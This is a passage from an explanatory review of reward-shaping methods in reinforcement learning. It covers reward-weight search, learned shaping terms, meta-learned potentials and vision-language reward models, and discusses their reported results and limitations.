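If candidates a, b and c have distance weights of 3, 8 and 4, the new distance weight is 3 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 5. The search calculates every other number the same way, then mixes the result with an existing candidate by choosing each number from one or the other at random. The mixture replaces the existing candidate only if it scores better. The search takes big steps while the candidates are very different, because b − c is large, and smaller steps as they become more alike. For the longer runs, a, b and c usually come from the candidates that did best in shorter runs.

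Dierkes and colleagues used three training lengths, each three times as long as the one before. For Humanoid with SAC, these were about 0.6, 1.7 and 5.2 million steps. To see how much the results depended on chance, they ran every search five times and trained ten new policies with the best configuration from each.

### What tuning both achieved

The table shows the median task scores. Humanoid and Ant are scored by distance walked, and Wipe by dirt removed, up to a maximum of 142.

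| What the search tuned | Humanoid, SAC | Humanoid, PPO | Ant, PPO | Wipe, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 3273 | 4196 | 6785 | 101 |
| Weights only | 5284 | 4464 | 6706 | 108 |
| Hyperparameters only | 4881 | 4826 | 8111 | 132 |
| Hyperparameters, with random weights | 5913 | 5112 | 8013 | 134 |
| Both | 6033 | 5433 | 8049 | 136 |

On Humanoid with SAC, tuning both the reward weights and the hyperparameters nearly doubled the distance and clearly beat tuning either alone. On Ant, almost all of the gain came from the hyperparameters, and tuning only the weights didn't help. Faust and colleagues' finding that weights matter more than hyperparameters therefore doesn't hold generally. It does hold on Humanoid with SAC, but the advantage was only 8%, compared with 489% in their study. The two studies used different versions of the robot and different training lengths, but the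 contrast suggests the benefit of tuning weights depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

In the fourth row's experiment, DEHB chose the hyperparameters but drew the reward weights at random for every candidate. On Humanoid with SAC, this gave 5913, statistically indistinguishable from the 6033 of the full search (p = 0.99). This is surprising because Awad and colleagues found DEHB up to 1,000 times faster than random search on other tuning problems.

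The success of random weights suggests that many sets of weights are good enough for Humanoid, and that trying a variety of them matters more than choosing the next set cleverly. Humanoid has only three reward weights and an overall scale, so random draws cover the possibilities fairly well. This doesn't mean that any weights will do, because the search kept only random weights that had scored well with their hyperparameters. With PPO, the full search was significantly better than random weights, by about 6%. It was also significantly better on Wipe, which has seven weights, but only by 2 points.

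The choice of task score affected how reliable the policies were. When Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the score from its average, the search favoured policies that did about equally well in every episode. On Humanoid with SAC, the typical variation fell from 12% to 1%, and the median distance rose slightly to 6103.

### What the search costs

Each search used as many training steps as 133 full-length runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC. Trying ten values for each of LunarLander's four weights would mean 10,000 combinations, or 30,000 runs at three runs per combination, and that wouldn't cover the hyperparameters. The time still adds up:

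| Environment | PPO | SAC | Average hardware in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 4 hours | 60 hours | 25 processor cores |
| Ant | 12 hours | 15 hours | 6 graphics processors |
| Humanoid | 36 hours | 60 hours | 6 graphics processors |
| Wipe | not tested | 120 hours | 32 processor cores |

A SAC search on Humanoid takes about 360 hours of GPU time. A university group can run this for a simulated robot, and nobody has to watch it. A search would be less practical for a system such as OpenAI's Dota 2 program, because one full training run took months.

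Tuning both didn't require a longer search than tuning one. In most of the SAC experiments, the combined search needed about a third of its steps to match the better of the two separate searches.

### Candidate rewards as slot machines

DEHB sets the length of each training round in advance. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead sets it as training proceeds, treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins and a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between trying different machines and playing the one that has paid best so far.

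ORSO treats each candidate reward as a slot machine with its own partly trained policy. To play a machine, the program trains that policy for another hundredth of a normal training run and measures its task score. It then picks which policy to train next. Unlike a slot machine, a policy usually improves with more training, so an early score can be misleading.

Suppose there are 16 candidates and enough computing time for five full training runs. Training the candidates to completion one at a time would leave 11 untested. ORSO can give each of the 16 a short trial lasting 1% of a full run, which takes 16% of one run in total, and spend most of the remaining time on the promising ones.

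Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which candidate to train next. A greedy rule usually trains the current leader and occasionally picks another candidate at random. This works well if early scores are a good guide to later ones, but it can get stuck on a reward whose scores rise quickly and then level off. The rule that did best on average, D³RB, tries to keep the regret of all candidates about equal. Regret here is how far a policy's score falls short of the best possible score, added up over all its turns. If one candidate falls short by 20 points per turn and another by 5, the better one gets roughly four times as many turns.

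For this rule, the paper proves a limit on how much regret any candidate can build up:

regret of any candidate ≤ 6 × d × √(n + 1) + an allowance for noisy scores

Here n is the number of turns the best candidate has had, and d measures how slowly it learns. A bad candidate therefore can't waste much more than the best one loses while it is learning. However, the proof assumes that the best candidate's accumulated score never falls behind any other candidate's after the same number of turns. This excludes a reward that starts badly and overtakes the others later, the case that makes early stopping risky.

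The experiments covered six simulated tasks, including Ant, Humanoid and two robot hands, with sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards and compute budgets of 5, 10 or 15 normal training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's task scores were 56% higher than those from training every candidate fully. With budgets of 10 runs or more, its average score also exceeded that of the expert-written rewards, even though the PPO hyperparameters had been tuned for those rewards. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ORSO on one graphics processor matched the expert rewards about as quickly as full training of every candidate did on eight.

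Simple rules also did much better than training every candidate in full, so most of the saving seems to come from stopping unpromising runs early. The choice of rule mattered more on Ant with 48 or 96 candidate rewards. There, D³RB still found a good reward, while the greedier rules did not beat the expert reward on average.

ORSO's budgets are much smaller than the 80 or 133 runs of Dierkes and colleagues, but ORSO doesn't tune hyperparameters, and it needs at least one good reward among its candidates. A language model wrote the candidates in these experiments, but they could also be random weights for a fixed list of terms, an option Zhang and colleagues mention. The Humanoid result with random weights makes this option look promising, at least when there are few weights.

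### What the designer still has to provide

A search still needs a task score separate from the shaped reward, as *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) illustrates. An AI agent tuned the reward of a simulated four-legged robot in successive batches of experiments, and the best policy had an error of 0.263 in following the commanded speed. Raising the weights on following commands increased the total reward to 174.1 but worsened the error to 0.282, so choosing between the two policies by total reward would have selected the worse one. Some weights also had to be quite precise. Penalties for instability improved tracking up to a weight of −10 but became destructive at −12.

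The task score itself may leave out something the designer cares about. Faust and colleagues used two different scores to search for reward weights that would teach a humanoid robot to stand up. The search found weights that did well by each score, but the robot didn't really stand up in either case. When the score was the environment's standard reward, the robot learned to jump and fall over and over. When the score was the height reached, it rose steadily but stopped just above kneeling. Zhang and colleagues point out that even writing a score is difficult for qualities such as a "nice" gait.

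Someone also has to choose the range to search for each weight. Dierkes and colleagues set each range from zero to the next power of ten above the default weight, so a default of 100 gave a range from 0 to 1,000. They assume that designers usually have a rough idea of how important each term is, which is reasonable, but that idea can be far off. In their best LunarLander result with PPO, the distance weight was about 3, the speed weight 1 and the tilt weight 0.2, although all three defaults are 100. With default hyperparameters, the landing time fell from 273 to 207. The ranges included these weights because they started at zero. This was the best of many results, and a typical search over the weights alone, scored by average landing time, did no better than the defaults.

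A search over weights can effectively remove a term by setting its weight close to zero, as with the tilt term, but it can't add a missing term or change a term's functional form. Dierkes and colleagues leave functional forms to future work. Language models can write new terms, although *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that after the first round they mostly adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum, which black-box search already does.

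The weights a search finds may also be no easier to reuse than handmade ones. Chiang and colleagues used the same robot and the same training building for both of their tasks, yet the search set the collision penalty at 0.12 for driving to a point and 34 for following a path. Relative to the weight on distance, the penalty was about 100 times larger for path following. Dierkes and colleagues warn that their weights and hyperparameters must be used together for the best performance, so changing the algorithm can also mean searching again.

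Recent work still searches separately for each environment. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) tested reward-search methods on two walking robots, ANYmal-D and Cassie, each on flat and on rough ground. Every method could try 72 rewards, with a policy trained for each. The paper also tested traffic-light control on four road networks, two of them in Cologne, with a limit of 128 rewards.

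## Can an agent adjust its own shaping while it learns?

Black-box search has to train a policy for a while before it can evaluate a set of reward weights. But the learning algorithm is a known calculation, so a program can work out how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy's last update. It can then adjust the shaping in small steps within a single training run.

### One problem inside another

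Call the numbers that define the policy θ and the numbers that define the shaping η. For a neural network, θ stands for thousands or millions of numbers, while η might be a single reward weight or a second network. The agent changes θ to increase the shaped return, J_shaped. The program changes η to increase the task score, J_task, of the policy that results:

choose η to maximise J_task(θ*(η)), where θ*(η) is the θ that maximises J_shaped(θ, η)

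Researchers call this a two-level or bi-level problem. Solving it exactly would take a complete training run for every η. The usual shortcut considers only the policy's next update:

θ′ = θ + α × ∂J_shaped(θ, η)/∂θ

Here α is the policy's learning rate. The new policy θ′ depends on η because the shaped return does, and the task score depends on θ′. The chain rule connects the two:

dJ_task(θ′)/dη = dJ_task/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

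The program multiplies how much a small change in the policy would improve the task score by how much the shaping changes the policy. It then multiplies the product by a separate learning rate, β, and adds the result to η.

Suppose the policy is a single number θ, the agent follows only the shaping term ηθ, and the task score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. Both θ and η start at 0, and α = 0.1. The derivative of ηθ with respect to θ is η, so the first update gives θ′ = 0 + 0.1η, which is 0. Raising η by 1 would raise θ′ by 0.1, and at θ′ = 0 the task score rises by 6 per unit of θ′. The derivative of the task score with respect to η is therefore 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. With β = 1, η rises to 0.6, and the next update moves θ to 0.06.

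If the program continues, θ passes 3 on the twelfth update. By then η is above 4, because it kept rising as long as θ was too low, and θ overshoots to about 6 before turning back. It then keeps swinging between roughly 0 and 6. The calculation includes only η's effect on the next update, although the same η keeps pushing the policy after that. In this example, the swings die out if the agent follows the task score as well as the shaping term.

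A real agent has to estimate these derivatives from its episodes. If left turns tend to come before a high task return, making them more likely should raise the task score. Rewarding left turns makes them more likely, so the program raises that reward.

### Learning a whole reward

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied this idea to the bird that looks for worms in dead-end corridors. The bird plans its actions instead of learning a policy, so only its reward changes. Planning is also a calculation, so the program can work out how each number in the reward affects the bird's next action. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the reward settles, typically at a point where no small change would improve it.

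Adjusting the reward helped birds that planned three or four steps ahead but made no visible difference to a bird that planned six steps ahead. This fits the earlier finding that added rewards compensate for an agent's limits.

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the calculation to agents that learn a policy. Their method, LIRPG, uses a second neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a reward between −1 and 1. LIRPG trains the policy on the task reward plus this learned reward, and trains the reward network on the task reward alone. Strictly, each update of the reward network needs a new episode played by the updated policy. To save time, LIRPG reuses the old episode and gives more weight to actions that the updated policy has become more likely to take.

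A2C with LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on each of 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, on a scale based on human scores. But Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two new settings and reported the best results, while plain A2C used its default settings. Picking the best of 24 noisy results would produce some improvement even if the learned reward did nothing, so the smaller gains are weak evidence.

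Their second experiment used the same settings for all five tasks. Simulated robots received their usual rewards as a single total every 20 steps, which made it harder to tell which actions had earned them. LIRPG improved PPO's results on four robots but worsened them on Ant. When the researchers trained policies on the learned reward alone, three of the five robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The reward network had evidently learned much of what the tasks required.

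### Learning how far to trust a shaping term

A designer often has some idea of what should help but doesn't know how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the designer's shaping term f and learn its weight z, which can differ from one state and action to another:

reward = r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

A small neural network produces the weights, which all start at about 1. The method, BiPaRS, has three versions. The first feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input, so the program can directly calculate how the policy responds to them. The second uses the one-step calculation. The third also tracks how earlier weights influenced the current policy, which takes much more computation.

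Hu and colleagues tested all three on Cart Pole. The agent lost 1 point if the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The shaping term gave 0.1 points for pushing the cart in the direction that straightens the pole. In the variant with only two possible actions, PPO without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and every shaping method came close to 200. Learned weights had no clear advantage here because simply adding the term already worked.

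Then the researchers reversed the term, so that it penalised straightening the pole by 0.1 points. Agents that simply added it to the reward did badly throughout training. When the agent had two actions to choose from, two versions of BiPaRS did better than PPO without any shaping. When the agent could choose how hard to push, the same two versions came close to the unshaped result of about 180 steps, and the third reached 130.

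The agents learned negative weights for the harmful term instead of ignoring it, which turned its penalty for straightening the pole into a reward. A consistently wrong term is as informative as a correct one once the agent knows to reverse its sign. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies that started with the weights from this test, the policies learned faster and ended up better than those trained without shaping.

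Another test used random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, which contained no useful information. BiPaRS did better than simply adding these rewards, but they still hurt performance with two actions, where BiPaRS reached only about 150 steps, compared with 170 for no shaping.

The researchers also tried learning one weight for the whole environment. When the shaping term was fully helpful or fully harmful, this simpler method learned faster and better than all three versions of BiPaRS. Separate weights did better only when the term was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left. A designer who believes a term is about equally useful everywhere may therefore do better with one learned weight.

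On five simulated walking and swimming robots, the shaping term rewarded low motor force, which conflicts with moving well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, two versions of BiPaRS did far better than the alternatives. Their policies first reduced the force, then raised it again because using less force had lowered the task score.

### Looking beyond the next update

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, present BARFI, a method that estimates how a change in the shaping would affect the policy at the end of training. The one-step calculation leaves out these longer-term effects.

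Suppose the shaped return in the one-number example is ηθ − θ²/2. Its derivative with respect to θ is η − θ, so training with a fixed η stops at θ = η. Raising η by 1 moves this end point by 1 but the next update by only 0.1. From the same starting point, the derivative of the task score with respect to η is therefore 6 × 1 = 6 instead of 0.6, because it includes η's effect through the end of training, not just on the next update.

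In general, write g(θ, η) for the derivative of the shaped return with respect to θ. Training stops where g = 0. If η changes slightly, θ has to change just enough to keep g at 0, which gives:

dθ*/dη = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂g/∂η

In the example, ∂g/∂θ is −1 and ∂g/∂η is 1, so the result is 1. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, ∂g/∂θ is a table with 100 million entries, and inverting it would take a great deal of computation. BARFI approximates the result without writing out the table, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. It also doesn't have to store all the policy's earlier updates, which would be necessary if it traced the effect of η back through each one.

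BARFI learns a weight for the task reward, a weight for the designer's term, and an extra reward, all of which can vary by state. It also adjusts the discount factor, favouring low values that still give a good task score. A low discount factor works only if the reward quickly indicates which actions are good.

In the tests on Cart Pole, the designer's term rewarded the agent for copying either a good policy or a bad one. In Mountain Car, it rewarded copying a good policy or simply moving fast, which is only loosely related to reaching the goal. The table shows the average scores:

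| Method | Cart Pole, good advice | Cart Pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Difference between successive bonuses | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI cost a little performance when the advice was good and prevented a collapse when it was bad.

In the last row, good advice failed and bad advice worked. Gupta and colleagues had tried to make the bonus potential-based by using it as the potential. But this bonus depends on the agent's action, so the guarantee for potentials that depend only on the state doesn't apply. If following the advice earns a bonus of 1 at every step, the converted term is γ × 1 − 1, or −0.01 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that keeps following the advice is penalised each time.

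They also tested an oversized penalty on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for motor force. At the usual weight, BARFI and ordinary training both worked. With the penalty multiplied by four, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress. A designer needs something close to this when an old weight no longer suits a new robot, but this is a single test with one penalty.

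### A second agent that sets the reward

Another approach avoids calculating derivatives through the policy's training. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) uses two agents. The policy agent acts in the environment. The reward agent receives the state and the policy agent's action, and its own "action" is a number that is added to the policy agent's reward. The reward agent is trained only on the task reward.

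For the reward agent, the policy agent is part of the environment. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore find out by trial and error which numbers lead to behaviour that earns more task reward. The method, ReLara, uses SAC for both agents. However, the policy agent changes as it learns, so the reward agent's environment keeps changing. The researchers have no proof that the pair will settle on a good policy.

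ReLara was tested on ten tasks that gave a reward of 1 only when the agent met the target, such as getting a robot to stand up. It had the highest average score over training of seven algorithms on eight tasks. The largest gap was in pushing a cube to a target, where ReLara averaged 58.7 and no other algorithm exceeded 0.6. Some of its leads were negligible, and PPO was slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

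At first the reward agent outputs random numbers, which contain no information about the task but push the policy to try more actions, making a first success more likely. Ma and colleagues also switched the reward agent off for either the first or the second half of training. Switching it off in the first half did more harm, though the results fluctuated more without it in the second half.

### Shaping from success rates

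Successes and failures can also provide a reward directly, without a second agent. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for being in states that have often appeared in successful attempts. For each state s, their method, SASR, counts appearances in successful attempts, N_S, and in failed ones, N_F. The basic success rate is:

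N_S / (N_S + N_F)

With only a few attempts, this number is unreliable. SASR therefore draws the reward at random from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters N_S + 1 and N_F + 1. Its average is:

(N_S + 1) / (N_S + N_F + 2)

A state that the agent has never visited gets a random number between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. After 18 appearances in failed attempts and none in successful ones, the average falls to 0.05. New states therefore get higher numbers on average than states that have only led to failure, which encourages exploration. A state with 80 successful and 18 failed appearances averages 0.81, and its random draws stay fairly close to that.

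Robots rarely return to exactly the same state, so SASR also counts similar states, giving them less weight the more they differ. For a four-legged robot learning to stand, SASR's shaping rewards had no clear pattern at first but later rose with the robot's height. A designer would probably have chosen height as a shaping term, and SASR produced a similar term from a reward that only marked success.

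Rewarding an agent for each step in a promising state may encourage it to loiter there. If it waits until time runs out, the attempt counts as a failure and lowers the state's success rate. This should discourage loitering over time, but there is no guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

Ma and colleagues compared SASR with ten other algorithms on 14 tasks, training each ten times. SASR had the highest final score on ten tasks and tied for the highest on two. ReLara did better at reaching a target that moved between episodes, and a method that rewards novelty was slightly ahead on Montezuma's Revenge.

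The same comparison shows how unreliable learned shaping can be when another team runs it. ROSA, an earlier method in which a second agent decides when to add shaping, scored lower than plain SAC on seven of the 14 tasks and higher on five. On the reaching task, ROSA scored 0.1 and SAC scored 156.5. SASR's developers ran the comparison, and several of them had also developed ReLara, so ROSA might have done better with more tuning.

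### Before the first success

The gradient methods need task scores to differ between episodes early on. If every episode scores 0, the agent's estimate of the first factor in the chain rule is 0, and η doesn't change, however strongly η affects the policy. LIRPG's robot tests delayed the task rewards but didn't remove them. In Hu and colleagues' version of Cart Pole, the agent loses a point whenever the pole falls, so even an untrained agent gets feedback. Neither experiment shows that the method could find a goal the agent never reaches by chance.

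Before the agent's first success, ReLara and SASR can at least vary its behaviour, but their rewards contain no information about where the goal is. A designer's hint about distance to the goal provides that information, even if its weight is wrong.

Noise is also a problem, because the program estimates both factors in the chain rule from a limited number of episodes and multiplies them. If one estimate has the wrong sign by chance, the shaping moves in the wrong direction, and the policy then learns from a worse reward. More episodes per adjustment would make the estimates more reliable, but the shaping would adapt more slowly.

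### New settings to tune

Each of these methods replaces some reward weights with its own settings. Sorg and colleagues chose the reward's learning rate separately for each planning depth, and the best values ranged from 0.00005 to 0.01, a factor of 200.

Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher in the tests with harmful and random shaping than in the test with a helpful term, because they wanted the weights to move away from 1 quickly. But a designer who didn't know whether a term was harmful wouldn't know which rate to use. In the robot tests, Hu and colleagues also scaled the force term by hand, with factors from 10 for one robot to 100 for another, so that it started out about as large as the task reward.

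BARFI needs a warm-up period, during which the agent learns from the sum of the task reward and the designer's term. If the term is misleading, the agent learns the wrong behaviour during a long warm-up, but a short one leaves little data for the first adjustment.

The overall weight on the shaping also still has to be chosen by hand. ReLara usually did best with a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, though the exact value didn't matter much. SASR did well at weights from 0.4 to 0.8 and worse at 0.2 and 1. It was also sensitive to the share of past states it kept. Keeping all of them made the success rates look certain too soon, and keeping 1% slowed learning. Each method kept the same settings for all its main experiments, which takes much less work than tuning each task separately. However, those experiments all had sparse rewards, and ReLara's developers warn that its extra rewards may be unnecessary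 or even harmful where the task reward already gives detailed feedback.

Researchers have not settled how quickly the shaping should change. If it changes slowly, the agent spends much of its training on a bad reward, but if it changes quickly, the agent may not have time to adapt to one reward before the next replaces it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as unresolved.

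## Can shaping be learned from earlier tasks, demonstrations or video?

Learning a shaping term takes less work per environment if the term can be reused. A robot that has to find a heat source in several buildings needs a new map for each, but its temperature gauge works the same way in all of them. If rising readings led to the source in the first building, the robot could use them as a shaping reward in the second, without anyone having to design one. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *Autonomous Shaping*, proposed learning shaping from a sequence of related tasks like these.

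The agent describes each state both by what identifies it within the current task, such as a position on the map, and by sensor readings that mean the same thing in every task. Once the agent has solved a task, it has a rough estimate of the return to expect from each state, so it can fit a function that predicts this return from the sensor readings alone. It then uses that function as the potential in a new task.

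Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, tested whether shaping can be learned from earlier tasks, using an agent that moves a rod around obstacles until its tip touches a target. Five beacons gave off signals that weakened with distance, and one always stood on the target. The agent practised in small workspaces and then faced a much larger one, where the shortest solution took 69 moves. Without practice, it needed over 100,000 moves to reach the target for the first time. After one practice task it needed at most about 70,000, and after six, between 20,000 and 40,000. Practice didn't reduce the number of episodes the agent took to settle on a good route, perhaps because it first had to unlearn overly optimistic estimates.

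The method depends on sensor readings meaning the same thing in each task. In another test, the agent practised with a beacon on the target, then had to find the target with the beacon placed at random. It could take nearly four times as long as an agent with no practice, and more practice made this worse. Shaping still helped when the beacon was only somewhat out of place. The tasks also have to reward the same thing, since a robot that has learned to follow heat gets no useful guidance if its next job is to find the exit.

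### A starting point for a family of tasks

Even closely related tasks may need different potentials. In Cart Pole, the agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not the pole's length. A lean that is easy to correct with one pole may be impossible to correct with another. A program that fits one potential to many poles averages over these differences.

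Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, instead look for a potential that adapts quickly to each new task. Let θ stand for the numbers in the neural network that computes the potential, and Lᵢ for the network's prediction error on task i. One update on that task gives:

θᵢ = θ − α × ∂Lᵢ(θ)/∂θ

Here α is a learning rate. Meta-learning, or learning across tasks, chooses the starting point θ that minimises the average of Lᵢ(θᵢ), the error after the update.

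Suppose the potential is a single number that should be 0 in task A and 10 in task B, and that one update removes 10% of the error in A and 90% in B. Starting halfway, at 5, leaves an error of 4.5 in A and 0.5 in B after the update. Starting at 1 leaves an error of 0.9 in both. The second start is further from the right value for B, but the update removes most of that error.

The network has two outputs. One estimates the best return from each state and serves as the potential. The other estimates how much worse each action is than the best one, which is enough to choose actions. On a new task, the program alternates between improving the choice of actions under the shaped reward and improving the potential. If the new task has different actions, the program keeps the potential fixed and trains a policy from scratch.

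An earlier version of the paper, *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), reports the gain for poles between 0.25 and 5 units long. On 40 poles new to the network, the typical agent reached the maximum score of 200 after 4 updates, while an agent with the same starting network but no shaping needed 8. The preparation took 500 rounds of training on 10 poles each, so it is worthwhile only if many similar tasks follow or each would take a lot of training to learn from scratch.

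In the 2021 experiments, Zou and colleagues trained a potential on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 40 new ones. New policies learned faster with it than with the usual hand-designed potential, the distance to the goal. That distance ignores walls, whereas the learned potential takes the whole map as input. Potentials made of random numbers hardly helped, even though they leave the best policy unchanged.

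All the tasks must use the same state representation, so the robot usually can't change between tasks. Zou and colleagues also don't expect the method to work across fundamentally different tasks, such as pushing, sliding and pressing with a robot hand. A designer still has to decide which tasks belong to the family.

### A classifier for each stage

Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's attempts from an expert's, and rewards the agent for attempts that resemble the expert's. As the agent improves, the two become harder to distinguish, until the classifier gives the same output for everything and can't be used to train a new agent.

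Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, train their classifiers on a difference that doesn't disappear. They divide a task into stages. For opening a cabinet, the robot approaches the handle, then grasps it and pulls, then lets the door come to rest. For each stage k, a classifier learns to tell attempts that got beyond the stage from attempts that didn't. Demonstrations can serve as examples of success, but the method also works without them. The reward for arriving in state s′ during stage k is:

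R(s′) = k + ⅓ × tanh(Dₖ(s′))

Dₖ is the classifier's output, which is higher for states that resemble those in the more successful attempts. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every state in stage 1 earns between 0.67 and 1.33 points, and every state in stage 2 earns between 1.67 and 2.33. Entering the next stage therefore always raises the reward, and within a stage the reward depends on the classifier's output.

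Mu and colleagues learned a reward on some objects, then used it to train new policies on others, all in simulation:

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it | 74 | 1,600 |
| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward worked much better than a reward equal to the number of the robot's current stage. It did about as well as the benchmark's handwritten reward on the first two tasks, but not on cabinet doors. The handwritten reward for cabinets took over 100 lines of code, with 10 candidate terms and many constants. DrS required only two handwritten yes-or-no tests, for whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough.

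The division into stages matters more than the exact tests. In the pick-up task, counting the object as "close to the goal" at 10 centimetres instead of 2.5 made little difference. Merging three stages into two slowed learning, and with a single stage the reward failed on new objects. The tests are easy to write in a simulator, where the position of every object is available, but a real robot would need touch sensors or cameras to detect whether it is holding the handle.

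The robot receives this reward at every step, so it could still learn to loiter in the last stage if success ended the episode. The experiments also changed only the objects. Mu and colleagues expect that a reward for approaching, grasping and moving could work with a different gripper, but they didn't test that.

### Judging progress from video

Someone has to write new stage tests for every type of task. A model that estimates progress from a video and a written instruction would need only a new instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to help judge robots, and many of these methods estimate progress. A designer can use such an estimate as a shaping potential.

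VIP, an early example from 2022, turns each camera image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the one for an image of the goal. The score rises as the distance shrinks. This score can be misleading when a task requires a detour. If a robot has a poor grip on a cup and backs away to try again, the image may look less like the goal even though the robot is doing the right thing.

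Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, made it possible to prompt a model directly for an estimate of task progress. GVL, from 2024, gives such a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each. Shuffling makes the model rely on the content of each frame, because in the original order it could simply give each frame a higher number than the last. GVL needs no further training of the model.

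Researchers often test progress models by checking whether later frames of a successful demonstration get higher scores. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time passes this test. A stopwatch, for example, would get a perfect result. If a robot lifts a cup after five seconds and drops it after eight, the stopwatch would give its highest score after the cup has fallen, and a policy trained on that score would get no extra reward for holding the cup.

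Newer methods train vision-language models specifically to evaluate robots' performance. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, describes Robometer, which jointly learns to estimate progress, recognise success and compare attempts.

### How accurate are trained reward models?

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect). Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so they used a program to turn some of these into failures. The program cut some videos off before the task was finished. For others, it kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

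Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose scores people had checked. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.665. Among general models from 2025, GPT-5 mini came close with 0.691, while GPT-5 had 0.811 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.851.

The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots and scenes. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place videos, but by 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. On a set that included laying a table and making coffee, its error was 1.20, while GPT-5 mini's was 0.32. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will judge a new robot well.

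The researchers also used the scores to improve a policy on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and in the other it had to open a drawer. The policy had seen neither setting before. For comparison, they trained with rewards from a person and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics:

| Source of reward | Average scoring error | Monkey on towel | Drawer opened |
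|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so the Gemini model's gain on the monkey task is one extra success. The difference between the two models is much larger and fits the simulated experiments, where more accurate reward models also led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83).

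A person would easily spot the Gemini model's mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks to an attempt in which the arm was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked for a description of that video, it generated one in which the arm had placed the toy on the towel. If such errors are frequent, the policy can learn to hold the toy above the towel without putting it down.

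RoboReward scores each attempt only at the end, so it mainly replaces the person who would otherwise judge the result and doesn't guide the robot from step to step. Its score from 1 to 5 still contains more information than a success-or-failure label, and in simulation, policies learned much faster from learned progress scores than from learned success-or-failure labels.

### What the camera doesn't show

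Judging individual steps seems to be harder than judging finished attempts. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models and methods on 1,117 videos of real robots. They looked for cases in which appearances and results come apart:

- The robot makes the right movement, but it has no effect.
- The robot puts the object in the wrong place.
- The robot achieves something and then loses it again.
- The camera can't see whether the task succeeded.

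The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the good ones, but scores during an attempt followed how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks. None of the 27 signalled when the view needed to judge the task was missing, so if the robot's own arm hides the drawer, the designer still gets a score, with no warning that it is a guess.

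Adding a camera may fix a particular blind spot once someone notices it, but training may lead a policy to exploit it before the designer does. A rising success rate can hide the resulting errors. In CriticHack, an experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

### Asking which attempt is better

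Instead of asking a vision-language model for a score, a program can show it two results and ask which is closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, trains a reward model on many such answers. The usual way to do this assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

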